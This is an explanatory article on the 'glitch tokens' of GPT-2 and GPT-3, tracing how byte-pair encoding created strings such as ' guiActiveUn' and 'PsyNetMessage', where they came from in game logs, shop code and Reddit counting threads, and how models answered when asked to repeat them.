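# The lesser-known glitch tokens of GPT-2 and GPT-3: " RandomRedditorWithNo", " guiActiveUn", "PsyNetMessage" and others

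## What a glitch token is and how this set was found

A glitch token is an entry in a language model's vocabulary that the model cannot reliably repeat and that causes erratic output when it appears in a prompt. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) described well over a hundred of them in GPT-2 and GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2019 and 2020 and which share a vocabulary. " SolidGoldMagikarp" became famous, but equally strange tokens such as " RandomRedditorWithNo", " guiActiveUn", "PsyNetMessage" and "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" received less attention. Many glitch tokens are Reddit usernames or fragments of text from computer games and online shops.

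### What a model does with a token

Before a model reads text, a program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and passes on each token's number, called the token index. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare word takes several. A space before a word is part of the token, so the same word with and without the space has two different entries in the vocabulary.

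The model stores an embedding for every index, which is a list of numbers that represents the token. In the smallest GPT-2, the list has 768 numbers. They start as random values, and training adjusts them a little at a time as the model processes text. If a token rarely occurs in the training text, training has little chance to adjust its embedding, and the token ends up under-trained.

The model's layers turn the embeddings of a prompt into a list of numbers called the final state, h. To choose the next token, the model takes the output vector u_i of each token i in the vocabulary, multiplies it by h number by number, and adds up the products. The sum is the token's logit, z_i = h · u_i. The chance of choosing token i is proportional to exp(z_i / T), where T is the temperature. At temperature 0 the model always takes the token with the highest logit, so the same prompt should give the same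 answer every time.

Even repeating a single-token string depends on both the input and output embeddings. The input embedding must carry enough information for the layers to distinguish the token from the 50,256 others, and the final state must then give that token the highest logit. GPT-2 ties its embeddings, so it uses the same vector for the token in both steps.

### How the vocabulary came about

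OpenAI built the vocabulary with byte-pair encoding (BPE). In a tutorial on coding BPE from scratch, Raschka traces it to a data-compression algorithm that Philip Gage described in 1994. GPT-2's version starts with the 256 possible bytes, the small units in which computers store text. It counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in a large body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, replaces that pair with the new token throughout the text, and counts again. The 256 bytes, the 50,000 tokens created by these merges and one end-of-text marker make 50,257 entries, the figure in the GPT-2 configuration published by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. OpenAI reused this vocabulary for GPT-3.

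Token indices follow the order of the merges. The bytes are numbered 0 to 255, the first merge made token 256, and the rest follow in sequence. Each merge joins the most frequent pair, and a new pair can never occur more often than the tokens in it, so the count of the merged pair falls or stays level as merging goes on. A high index therefore means that the string was comparatively rare in the text BPE was trained on.

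BPE built " guiActiveUnfocused" (token number 30210) in steps, from " guiActive" (18472) and then " guiActiveUn" (29372). " guiActive" was common enough to be merged fairly early. Some 10,900 merges later, " guiActive" followed by "Un" was the most frequent pair left, so BPE joined the two. After another 838 merges, it joined " guiActiveUn" and "focused", which left " guiActiveUn" almost unused. Wherever " guiActiveUnfocused" occurs in a text, the tokenizer applies both merges and the model receives only the longest token. The model receives " guiActiveUn" only when something other than "focused" comes next, because of a typing error, a line that breaks off, or a researcher who types the fragment into a prompt on purpose. " guiActiveUn" stayed in the vocabulary because BPE has no step that removes an entry.

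A vestigial token is one left over from building a longer token. If ABC is common in a text and AB hardly ever occurs without C, BPE still has to make AB (or BC) before it can make ABC. AB then stays in the vocabulary almost unused.

The clearest sign of one is a pair of close index numbers. " RandomRedditor" is number 36173 and " RandomRedditorWithNo" is 36174, while "WithNo" already had an entry, number 35992. The consecutive numbers are consistent with "WithNo" following " RandomRedditor" every time, because the pair would then have been exactly as frequent as the merge just made, and would have been merged in the next round or very soon after. By the same reasoning, the gap of 838 between " guiActiveUn" and its successor probably means that the fragment had some other ending in a small share of cases.

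Wider gaps, such as the 1,251 merges between "GoldMagikarp" (42202) and " SolidGoldMagikarp" (43453), need another explanation. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, a post from September 2024, notes that Reddit writes usernames after "u/", and that the tokenizer splits "u/SolidGoldMagikarp" into "u", "/", "Solid" and "GoldMagikarp". The full token does not apply there because it begins with a space. "GoldMagikarp" was therefore also used without the full token, which gave it a higher count.

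Tokens can also have close numbers just because they come from the same source. " externalTo", " unfocusedRange", " guiActiveUnfocused", " guiIcon", " externalToEVA" and " externalToEVAOnly" are numbered consecutively from 30208 to 30213, as one would expect if the same files contain all six strings and they therefore occur equally often.

Two tokens can share a stretch of letters without one having grown out of the other. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) arranged many of the strings in fourteen nested families in their follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, and one family consists of "PsyNet" and "PsyNetMessage". But their published list has " PsyNet", with a space in front, as number 36130, and "PsyNetMessage" as number 28666. BPE therefore made "PsyNetMessage" 7,464 merges before " PsyNet", and a merge cannot drop a space, so " PsyNet" cannot have been a step towards "PsyNetMessage". " PsyNet"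 must have arisen separately, from places where the name followed a space, and "PsyNetMessage" came from other pieces.

### Why the tokenizer does not take the longest match

An annotated copy of GPT-2's encoder on Hugging Face shows how the tokenizer handles new text. It first splits the text into words, each with the space before it, and breaks each word into its smallest pieces. It then joins the neighbouring pair whose merge BPE learned earliest, and repeats this until none of the remaining pairs is on the list of merges. It does not look for the longest entry that fits the text.

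The difference shows up in " practition" (17629), which long puzzled people who studied the list. *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, a 2023 post on the origins of the strings, said it would "probably remain a mystery". *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* later searched for it in OpenWebText, a public re-creation of the web text used to train GPT-2. " practitioners" (24068) occurs in 14,646 of the archive files and " practitioner" (32110) in 9,942, but " practition" occurs as a separate token in only 13. Nearly all of these are accidents, such as "practitioneer", "practitioning" and "practition-ers", where a line break left a stray hyphen. The fragment is a by-product of the longer words, and it isn't peculiar to GPT-2's text, since the tokenizers of GPT-4 and GPT-4o also contain it.

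One of the accidents is the misspelling " practitionerr". A tokenizer that took the longest match would split it into " practitioner" and "r", but GPT-2's splits it into " practition" and "err". The post doesn't explain this split, which results from the order of merges. "err" is number 8056, so its merge comes long before the one that makes " practitioner" and uses up the "er" required for the later merge. A vestigial token like " practition" can therefore reappear where a longer token would have fitted, though too rarely for a model to get much training on it.

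### How the odd strings came to light

Rumbelow and Watkins found the broken tokens by accident. In January 2023, at SERI MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, they were developing a way to search for prompts that make a model produce a chosen output. The method relies on tokens with related meanings having embeddings close together, which they had explored with k-means clustering. That algorithm starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing.

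Many of the clusters made sense. To find out what each was about, the researchers looked up the token nearest to its centre, and in run after run they found the same handful of strings: " TheNitromeFan", " SolidGoldMagikarp", "cloneembedreportprint", and what looked like control characters. Most of these did not belong to the cluster whose centre they were nearest to. This can happen because a token near the middle of the whole cloud of tokens can be the closest one to many centres, but it belongs to only one cluster. Many of the odd tokens were near the middle, at least in the smallest GPT-2 model and in GPT-J, an open model with the same vocabulary.

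Web searches explained little, so the two asked ChatGPT, which repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute". To test for this failure, they wrote twelve requests to repeat a string, with slightly different wording and quotation marks. They gave these to davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Unlike ChatGPT, this model let them set the temperature to 0 and did not change from one day to the next.

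They then tested all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. They put each one in a "Please repeat" prompt for davinci-instruct-beta and used pattern matching to compare the answer with the original, ignoring capitalization and quotation marks. The model repeated the vast majority correctly, which left a few thousand candidates. They gave these to ChatGPT in lists of fifty, asked it to copy each list as accurately as possible, and removed every token it copied correctly, leaving 374.

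The 374 tokens were sorted by judgement into two classes. About 133 were classed as "truly weird" because ChatGPT stalled on them or produced something unrelated, or because davinci-instruct-beta gave an insulting, sinister or bizarre reply. The other 241 were "merely confused". These are mostly the ends of familiar words. ChatGPT repeated "bsite" as "website", "ignty" as "sovereignty" and "ysics" as "physics". It could easily produce the fragment inside the word but had great difficulty producing it alone. The published catalogue consists of the "truly weird" class. It grew from 133 entries to 141 within days, and *SolidGoldMagikarp III* uses a "somewhat imperfect list of 140".

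### Where the boundary runs

No measurement separates the two classes. Rumbelow and Watkins wrote that their working definition was "somewhat fuzzy", and " Leilan" and "aterasu" appear both in the catalogue and among the 241 "merely confused" tokens. " RandomRedditorWithNo", "oreAndOnline" and "externalActionCode" are classed as weird, but the shorter tokens they contain, "WithNo", "oreAnd" and "ActionCode", are classed as only confused. The sweep also dropped any token that ChatGPT happened to copy correctly in a list of fifty, even if it might fail badly in a prompt of its own. It missed "uyomi", which was added to the catalogue later.

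Glitch tokens can be defined more precisely for GPT-2. *A mechanistic explanation for SolidGoldMagikarp-like tokens* distinguishes unspeakable tokens, which can never have the highest logit whatever the prompt, from tokens that are only hard to get the model to output. Applying this test requires the model's output vectors, which OpenAI had not made public for GPT-3. For GPT-3 and ChatGPT, "glitch token" remained a description of behaviour under particular prompts.

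It is therefore worth keeping the term apart from two others that people often use for the same strings. "Under-trained" is a statement about how seldom a token occurred in training, and "vestigial" one about how it got into the vocabulary. The file counts in *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* show how the three come apart:

| Token | Index | OpenWebText files | Step towards a longer token? | Glitch behaviour |
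|---|---|---|---|---|
| " practition" | 17629 | 13 | yes | yes |
| "ortunately" | 4690 | 14 | yes | yes |
| " volunte" | 7105 | 34 | yes | mostly not |
| " behavi" | 6598 | 65 | yes | mostly not |
| " TheNitrome" | 42089 | 0 | yes | in the catalogue |
| " TheNitromeFan" | 42090 | 0 | no | in the catalogue |
| "ertodd" | 36481 | 125 | yes | in the catalogue |
| " petertodd" | 37444 | 29 | no | in the catalogue |

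" volunte" and " behavi" are vestigial, yet GPT-2 mostly handles them, apparently because misspellings and odd line breaks supply just enough examples. " TheNitromeFan" is not vestigial, since it is the full string at the end of its chain of BPE merges, but it is still absent from OpenWebText. Twenty-four of the catalogue's 141 entries did not come from merges. They are control characters, bytes once used to control printers and terminals, and they have token numbers below 256 because the vocabulary includes every byte.

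Rarity does not reliably predict which tokens are in the catalogue either. The catalogue includes "ertodd", which occurs in 125 files, but not " volunte", which occurs in 34. The counts may explain part of this mismatch. Each archive file bundles many web pages, so the number of files is only a rough guide to how often a token occurs. The counts also come from OpenWebText, which imitates GPT-2's training text, whereas the catalogue is based on the behaviour of GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which were trained on much more text.

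## Where the strings came from

OpenAI never released the text from which it built the vocabulary, so nobody can look up the pages that put " guiActiveUn" or "PsyNetMessage" there. Readers of the 2023 posts instead searched the web for places where people or programs use the strings. For some strings, they found an exact match, meaning a source in which the complete string has a clear function. For others, they found only a plausible origin, because part of the string is missing or because the string is so generic that many sources could have supplied it. The origins of a few strings remain unknown. Even an exact match shows only what kind of page a string belongs to, not which pages OpenAI collected.

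### The counters of Reddit

Users of r/counting, a Reddit forum, count upwards by posting one number per comment. By 2023, when Motherboard reported on the tokens in *ChatGPT Can Be Broken by Entering These Strange Words*, they had been counting for almost a decade and had reached nearly 5,000,000. Watkins told Motherboard that six of the tokens were usernames from the top ten of the forum's hall of fame, which ranks users by how much they have counted. One is " SolidGoldMagikarp", and the others are evidently " RandomRedditorWithNo", " TheNitromeFan", " Smartstocks", " Adinida" and " davidjl".

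The forum's statistics spreadsheet, *Counting to Infinity*, confirms three of the accounts. It lists TheNitromeFan and davidjl123 among its current editors and RandomRedditorWithNo among its past contributors. The last of these is the complete username, although it looks cut off. It may end at "No" because Reddit limits usernames to 20 characters, which is its exact length.

Only the username davidjl123 was shortened. GPT-2's tokenizer splits text wherever letters meet digits, before any merging starts. BPE never joins pieces across such a split, so it could build " davidjl" but not " davidjl123", however often the full name occurred. In *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, Willison reports that davidjl123 is top of the r/counting table with 163,477 posts, but writes only that the token "might" refer to this user. Five other tokens match names on the same leaderboard,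 so this match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

One reader found most of the names together in a file on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and suggested that OpenAI had collected them there rather than from Reddit. The file belonged to a bot that updates the r/counting leaderboard, so both explanations involve the same people and differ only on which copies of their names BPE counted. BPE merges a name into a single token only if it appears very often, and a leaderboard contains each name only a few times. The counting threads are a better candidate, since each runs for a thousand counts and Reddit prints the writer's name beside every comment. GitHub could account for the tokens only if OpenAI had collected a great many saved versions of the leaderboard.

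The tokens begin with a space, which narrows down their source a little further. In the spreadsheet, every name has "/u/" in front of it, as in "/u/TheNitromeFan", and the tokenizer cannot use " TheNitromeFan" after a slash. The token must have come from pages that print the bare name after a space, as a plain list of comments and their writers might.

### Kerbal Space Program

Kerbal Space Program, a game in which players build and fly rockets, stores spacecraft and saved games as plain text. Players post these files online when they report bugs. One saved game on GitHub, which a player shared to reproduce a bug in a docking port, contains the names srfN, istg and sqor.

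The strings around " guiActiveUn" belong to buttons. Many parts of a spacecraft have one, such as the button that unfolds a solar panel, and the saved game keeps a block of settings for each. A typical block contains these lines:

```
guiActive = True
guiIcon = Extend Panels
guiName = Extend Panels
guiActiveUnfocused = False
unfocusedRange = 2
externalToEVAOnly = True
```

The setting guiActiveUnfocused determines whether the button also works while the player is controlling another nearby craft or astronaut. unfocusedRange sets the maximum distance to that craft or astronaut, in metres. externalToEVAOnly limits this outside use to astronauts on a spacewalk, or EVA. Add-on developers set the same options in their code.

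The remaining names describe how a spacecraft fits together. attRot stores the angle at which a part is attached, and srfN records which other part it is fixed to by its surface. strutConnector is the game's internal name for a brace that players place between two parts to stop a rocket wobbling. Large rockets can have dozens of them, each with its own entry in the file.

All of these are exact matches. The six tokens numbered 30208 to 30213 are all settings from the block above or fragments of them, and their consecutive numbers suggest nearly identical counts. In program code the counts would probably differ, because an add-on's author writes down only the options that the button needs. A saved game contains the whole block for every button, whether or not anyone has changed a setting. The tokens therefore probably come from saved games, and since a single file can repeat the block hundreds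 of times, a fairly small number of long files may have been enough to produce them.

The block would also explain why BPE created " guiActive" so much earlier. The string appears on two lines of each block, once alone and once at the start of guiActiveUnfocused, so it was about twice as common as the others.

### Minecraft and Rocket League

Three tokens, including "ForgeModLoader" and "MpServer", come from the logs and crash reports of Minecraft, a building game that many people play with add-ons called mods. Forge, a widely used mod system, loads mods with a component called "ForgeModLoader", and in some versions the log file names start with that string. "MpServer" is the game's name for the world while a player is connected to a server.

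"UCHIJ" is a progress code in which each letter stands for a stage that a mod goes through as the game starts: unloaded, constructed, pre-initialized, initialized and post-initialized. A crash report prints the code once for every installed mod, so a player with 200 mods who posts one report adds about 200 copies to the web.

The 2023 post on the origins of the strings attributes two more tokens to Minecraft, "FactoryReset" and " partName". The first is almost certainly a slip for "FactoryReloaded", which is the token in the catalogue. MineFactory Reloaded is a well-known Forge mod for Minecraft, and its name appears without the space in its files, so the corrected token is an exact match. The case for " partName" is weaker, since programmers in any field might choose that name. Kerbal Space Program is a likelier source, though only a plausible one, because every part in its spacecraft files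 has the line "partName = Part", a few lines above its attRot.

"PsyNetMessage" comes from Rocket League, a game of football played with cars. PsyNet is the system through which the game communicates with the servers of its developer, Psyonix. Players who ask for help on Reddit often paste in their crash logs, in which line after line gives a time in brackets and then continues like this:

```
PsyNet: PsyNetRequestQue_X_1 SendRequest
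ID=PsyNetMessage_X_57 Message=PsyNetMessage_X_57
```

The 57 is the message number. The line contains "PsyNetMessage" twice, both times directly after an equals sign, which fits a token with no leading space. The same logs can also account for the separate token " PsyNet", because a space separates the time from "PsyNet". A Python library for behavioural experiments is also called PsyNet, but unlike the logs, it matches only the first part of "PsyNetMessage".

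### Shops, dragons and question marks

"BuyableInstoreAndOnline", "quickShipAvailable", "catentry" and several related tokens occur together in the HTML of a web shop's page for an ivory and champagne dress, where they describe stock and delivery. Another group comes from Puzzle & Dragons, a Japanese mobile game. " Mechdragon" and " Skydragon" are series of monsters in the game, " Leilan" is a character, and "aterasu" and "uyomi" are the ends of the names Amaterasu and Tsukuyomi, Japanese deities who also appear as characters. サーティワン ("thirty-one") comes from a dungeon in the Japanese game that was once sponsored by Baskin-Robbins, the ice-cream chain famous for its 31 flavours. Seven of the creatures in the dungeon had names that began with this word. Nobody has found a source for "?????-?????-". One guess is that it is what remains of hyphenated text in another alphabet, since software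 often prints a question mark in place of a character it cannot display.

Some smaller cases show how uneven the evidence is:

| Token | Likely source | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| " TPPStreamerBot" | a bot that copied a streamer's chat messages to Reddit; its maker came forward | exact match |
| "SpaceEngineers" | logs of the game Space Engineers | exact match |
| "assetsadobe" | addresses of photographs on nature.org, the site of the Nature Conservancy | exact match |
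| " largeDownload" | the links "View large" and "Download slide" in online journals, run together | plausible |
| "ItemTracker" | perhaps a service for managing laboratory samples | unknown |

The first round of searches, in 2023, did not find the source of "assetsadobe". *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* traced it by looking at the text that follows the token in OpenWebText, which is almost always the rest of an image address on nature.org. "natureconservancy" (token 41380) is numbered close to "assetsadobe" (41382) and probably comes from the same addresses. The earlier explanation, that it came from the web address of a separate charity, the Nature Conservancy of Canada, is no longer needed.

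### Did OpenAI remove the text before training?

Few people would choose these sources to train a language model. Rumbelow and Watkins conjectured in 2023 that OpenAI had built the vocabulary from raw web text and then trained the models on a more carefully selected collection. Shop code, game logs and counting threads would then have shaped the vocabulary but been left out of the training text, leaving tokens that hardly ever appeared in training. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, attribute glitch tokens in many models to the same kind of mismatch between how a tokenizer is made and how a model is trained, but this general explanation doesn't settle what happened with GPT-2.

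*A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, published under the name Lao Mein, calls the removal conjecture "unlikely to be true for most glitch tokens" but leaves the full argument for a later post. In its counts from OpenWebText, neither "GoldMagikarp" nor " TheNitromeFan" appears, and "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" occurs in a single file. Neel Nanda, who studies how language models work internally, had also remarked that " TheNitromeFan" does not appear there. The post gives no counts for " RandomRedditorWithNo", " guiActiveUn" or "PsyNetMessage", so these tokens remain untested.

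At first sight the zeros support removal more than they undermine it. Tokens with similar numbers had similar counts when BPE created them, which makes it possible to compare the odd tokens with ordinary words:

| Token | Index | OpenWebText files |
|---|---|---|
| " fortunately" | 39955 | 10,768 |
| "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" | 40242 | 1 |
| " volunteering" | 41434 | 10,598 |
| " behavioural" | 41672 | 7,724 |
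| " TheNitromeFan" | 42090 | 0 |

The string " TheNitromeFan" must have been roughly as common as " behavioural" in the text that BPE counted to build the vocabulary, but it is missing from OpenWebText. Counting files instead of occurrences may explain part of the gap, but it cannot reduce thousands of occurrences to zero, so the two sets of text clearly differed in this respect.

OpenWebText is only a re-creation of WebText, OpenAI's own collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least three. Outsiders built it later from the same kind of links, after some pages had changed or disappeared, and used their own software to extract the text. They also discarded near-duplicate pages, which could easily have included counting threads and crash logs. A string found in OpenWebText was very probably in WebText too, but if a string is absent, OpenAI may have removed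 it before training or the re-creation may have missed it.

Some of the odd tokens still occur in OpenWebText, the best available copy of the training text. Token 35496 in the catalogue is a run of 64 characters in which Ã and Â alternate, a pattern typical of text that software has decoded wrongly several times. Lao Mein found 9,468 instances of it there, all from archive.org, and the first page examined contained 200,000 characters of the same pattern. The image addresses from nature.org are present too. Removal of the source text therefore cannot be the general explanation for the tokens in the catalogue.

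GPT-2's output offers a further clue about the Reddit names. When Lao Mein prompted it with " TheNitromeFan", one continuation was a new paragraph about "the history of this subreddit". A model that had never seen the token in training would have had no basis for connecting it with Reddit. ChatGPT repeated the same token as "182", which suggests that a later model had seen it among numbers in training. Neither observation is strong evidence. The post shows only two continuations for " TheNitromeFan", and Lao Mein could not get GPT-2 to start counting, though a model trained on many of these threads might be expected to.

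Gregory Maxwell and Peter Todd, Bitcoin developers whose usernames are the tokens " gmaxwell" and " petertodd", had been the targets of a great deal of automated abuse on Reddit. Maxwell suggested that this spam was in the text when OpenAI built the vocabulary, and that somebody deleted it before training because it was repetitive. This would explain why two people who know each other are both in the catalogue. But if there was a deletion, it did not remove everything about them, since " petertodd" still occurs in OpenWebText and ChatGPT could describe both men correctly when a user asked about them by their ordinary names.

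The effect of such a deletion on the vocabulary depends on whether OpenAI ran BPE before or after it. OpenAI's 2019 paper on GPT-2 describes only WebText, with no separate collection for building the vocabulary. The natural practice is to run BPE on the text that the model will learn from, since the purpose is to compress that text. The paper reports that OpenAI removed duplicates and did some cleaning, but not whether it ran BPE before or after. If BPE came first, the conjecture doesn't require a secret second collection, because ordinary cleaning could have removed the strings from the training text. In the 2024 discussion *Found a really interesting pattern in GPT2 tokens*, a participant guessed that OpenAI had fitted the vocabulary of the much later GPT-4o, which contains a lot of Chinese spam, to the text "pre-cleaning" and never looked at the result. There is no direct evidence of either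 order for GPT-2.

GPT-3 is a simpler case. OpenAI reused GPT-2's vocabulary but trained the model on a different and much larger collection of text, so a mismatch could arise without anyone deleting anything. A string that filled a few hundred pages of the older text could get its own token and then make up only a tiny share of GPT-3's training data.

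## What the models did when asked to repeat the tokens

Most of the known sample answers come from Rumbelow and Watkins, who sent davinci-instruct-beta twelve requests such as "Please can you repeat back the string ' guiActiveUn' to me?" They tried these requests with 73 tokens at first and later with 133, and collected many thousands of answers.

The quotation marks around the string affect how the tokenizer splits it. Directly after a quotation mark, "rawdownload" is a single token, and ChatGPT failed to repeat it. After a space, the tokenizer splits the same letters into " raw" and "download", and ChatGPT repeated them without difficulty. Since the letters are identical, the failure must come from the token.

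### The kinds of answer

| Kind of answer | Token | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a different word | " guiActiveUn" | "reception" (ChatGPT) |
| a false spelling | " RandomRedditorWithNo" | "S-A-N-M-A-K-E-R-E" |
| another glitch token | "PsyNetMessage" | "?????-?????-", explained as a word for a member of the clergy |
| an insult | "StreamerBot" | "You're a jerk." |
| a non sequitur | " guiActiveUn" | "You are a banana." |

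All the examples except the first come from davinci-instruct-beta. That model also evaded many of the requests, with answers such as "I can't hear you" or "You are not authorized to access this information."

ChatGPT's substitutions were consistent at first. It gave "reception" for " guiActiveUn" over many attempts, and "Followers" for " Smartstocks". A couple of weeks later it gave "406" for " Smartstocks", and after that its replies stopped after the opening quotation mark. The same happened with most of the other tokens. A commenter on the follow-up post pointed out that a model would stop like this if it chose the end-of-text marker in place of the token. " Smartstocks" is the name of a Reddit counter, so "406" may come from the counting threads, like the "182" that ChatGPT gave for " TheNitromeFan".

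davinci-instruct-beta spelled words out although none of the twelve requests asked for spelling. Another of its attempts at " RandomRedditorWithNo" was "S-A-N-K-A-N-D-A-R-A", which also begins with the wrong letter. Some wrong answers were more consistent than they look. For " strutConnector" the model gave "Comet", "Canyon" and "Cease", and when it spelled the token it produced "C-A-T-E-R-P-O-O-L" and "C-A-T-O-N-E-Y". All of these begin with C, the first letter of "Connector" but not of the token.

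The word "unspeakable" may not fit every glitch token, because the model could write some of their strings when asked to repeat a different token. When Rumbelow and Watkins asked for 龍喚士, a string from Puzzle & Dragons, the model could answer " Dragonbound", but when they asked for " Dragonbound", it answered "Deity" all twelve times. It may have assembled " Dragonbound" from shorter tokens, though, and the printed answer does not show which tokens it used.

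Another reply attributed to these tests is "Hello, my name is Steve", in response to "ForgeModLoader". The name seems to come from Minecraft, whose default character is called Steve, but it is common enough that this could be a coincidence.

The string " newcom" kept appearing in the answers, whichever token the models were asked to repeat. Rumbelow and Watkins estimated that it was in about 15% of them. One reply to " guiActiveUn", for instance, was "The string ' newcom' is not a word". " newcom" is token 22315, a fragment of "newcomer", and the models could repeat it normally. Three other fragments, "slaught", "senal" and " volunte", appeared in the same way but much less often. GPT-2 and GPT-J never inserted these fragments, so the vocabulary they share with GPT-3 cannot explain the pattern. Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that the fragments had an unusual position among GPT-3's embeddings,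 but they could not check because OpenAI had not published the embeddings.

### Why the answers varied at temperature 0

The same prompt with " guiActiveUn" produced "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often, even at temperature 0, where each request should have had one fixed answer. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that the cause was rounding. If the model has no good answer, several tokens may have almost the same logit, and a tiny rounding error can determine which one it outputs.

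Research from 2025 supports much of this guess. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of the additions can change a sum. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published that September, gives an extreme example. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, the result is 0 because rounding removes the 0.1. If it first subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, the result is 0.1. A logit is the sum of many products, so the order in which they are added can shift it slightly.

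Such a shift matters only when two tokens have nearly equal probabilities. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models on twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size (the number of requests processed together). In one example, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The two answers differed from that word on. Using 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which reduces rounding error, almost eliminated the differences.

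The same service can round differently from one minute to the next because the batch size changes. A busy server groups more requests together, and the software then adds the numbers in a different order, so one user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service. A common explanation is that the chip's many parallel units finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab showed that this is not the cause in ordinary use, since the same calculation on the same chip gives exactly the same result every time. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) also attribute the differences to batch size.

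Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers had the same first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they diverged: 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and 8 said "New York City". With software that kept the order of additions the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

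The two answers to " guiActiveUn" fit this account well. Both start with "You are" and differ from the third word on, so a near-tie between " not" and " a" could have produced both. But nobody published the logits for that prompt or examined OpenAI's servers at the time, so the explanation remains an inference.

The other part of the guess, that a glitch token leaves the model maximally uncertain, is true only of some models. *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* (2023) gives the probabilities that several versions of GPT-3 assigned to tokens when asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp". The most likely first token from davinci-instruct-beta had a probability of only 22.75%. With a slightly longer prompt, text-davinci-002, a later model, gave the wrong token "dis" a probability of 99.99%, so rounding could hardly have changed its choice.

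Glitch tokens in newer models differ in the same way. In May 2023, *A Search for More ChatGPT / GPT-3.5 / GPT-4 "Unspeakable" Glitch Tokens* tested each of its tokens ten times at temperature 0 on gpt-3.5-turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT. " ForCanBeConverted" produced a different reply every time, while some of the others always produced the same one. Varying replies are therefore common with glitch tokens, but not universal.

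### Comparisons with ordinary strings

Rumbelow and Watkins measured how much worse GPT-J and two sizes of GPT-2 do on glitch tokens than on other text. They had to change the prompt because these three models, unlike davinci-instruct-beta, only continue a text. When asked to repeat a glitch token, the models almost always failed, often with an apology, and GPT2-xl occasionally output "I am the one who is the most powerful in the world."

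The new prompt instead showed the model a pattern of three lines, each with a string, an arrow and the same string again. The strings were "Turntable", " expectation" and "215", which gave examples with and without capitals, letters and a leading space. A fourth line had only the test string and the arrow, and the model had to complete it.

| Model | 85 glitch tokens | 100 English words | 100 nonsense strings |
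|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 18 (21%) | 82 | 89 |
| GPT2-xl | 43 (51%) | 98 | 94 |
| GPT-J | 17 (20%) | 100 | 100 |

The models copied nearly all of the nonsense strings, which were at least as unfamiliar as "PsyNetMessage". An unknown string is easy to copy if the tokenizer splits it into common pieces, so the strangeness of the text cannot explain why the glitch tokens were hard to copy.

Model size does not explain the results either. GPT2-xl repeated about half of the glitch tokens. GPT-J, which is much larger, repeated fewer than half as many, although it copied every word and every nonsense string. A token can therefore be a glitch token for one model and an ordinary one for another, even when both use the same vocabulary.

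A 2023 student project tried the twelve original requests on GPT2-small, adding "The string you said is:" to help the model. Over 1,000 trials, the model repeated 16% of the glitch tokens and 34% of the ordinary ones. The low score for ordinary tokens shows how much repetition depends on the prompt, since the same model had copied 82 of 100 words when it had examples to follow.

The project's main claim was that glitch tokens do more damage in complex tasks than in simple ones. For the simple task, the student gave the model a random sequence of tokens several times and checked whether it continued the repetition. The model scored about 90% with both glitch tokens and ordinary ones. The student later found that the code had used ordinary tokens in both halves of this test. After rerunning it correctly, the student withdrew the claim, because performance fell by a similar proportion in both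 tasks. The error was in the simple task, so the figures of 16% and 34% remain valid as a small, separate result.

### Do the answers mean anything?

Some of the wrong answers must have originated in the base model, before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions. *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* compared code-davinci-002 with three models that OpenAI had built from it. When asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", code-davinci-002 gave "dis" a probability of 32.04% and "dist" 32.74%, apparently the beginnings of "disperse" and "distribute". Text-davinci-002 gave almost all the probability to "dis", text-davinci-003 gave almost all of it to "dist", and ChatGPT said "distribute". The older davinci model gave each beginning less than 0.04%. The post gives figures only for this token but reports similar results for others.

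The same mistake appeared with a different prompt. A reader of the follow-up post asked text-davinci-003 to list words associated with each glitch token. The list for " SolidGoldMagikarp" began "Disperse, Allocate, Circulate", as if the token meant "distribute". Nothing about the Reddit user with that name explains those words. The model probably made this mistake because the token's embedding happened to resemble that of "distribute".

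For some tokens, the model's responses matched the subject. It responded to " gmaxwell" with "Cryptocurrency", "Blockchain" and "Bitcoin", which is correct for Gregory Maxwell, and to "SpaceEngineers" with words related to space and engineering. But it responded to " attRot", the Kerbal Space Program setting for the angle of a part, with words about gods and mythology. GPT-3 had therefore learned a good deal about some tokens in the catalogue and apparently nothing about others. However, "SpaceEngineers" and " gmaxwell" are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model can sometimes learn how a token is spelled and guess the subject from the name.

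When a token carries little information, the surrounding words can determine the model's answer. One reader asked ChatGPT to repeat "2+5=ertodd" and got "2+5=7". In a sentence about a Mechdragon from New Orleans, ChatGPT replaced the Mechdragon with "a person". One would expect both answers if the token had been left blank.

The most dramatic answers depended heavily on the prompt. The reader who collected the word lists also gave text-davinci-003 a list of glitch tokens, describing it as a coded language that something had invented to express its "internal state and objectives". The reader asked the model to write a sentence in this language and translate it. The model wrote about "a powerful being" that could distribute its "externalActionCode across the universe". Another participant suggested replacing the glitch tokens with random strings. The reader then sent the prompt with no tokens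 at all, and the model replied, "I am a sentient being, striving to reach my highest potential".

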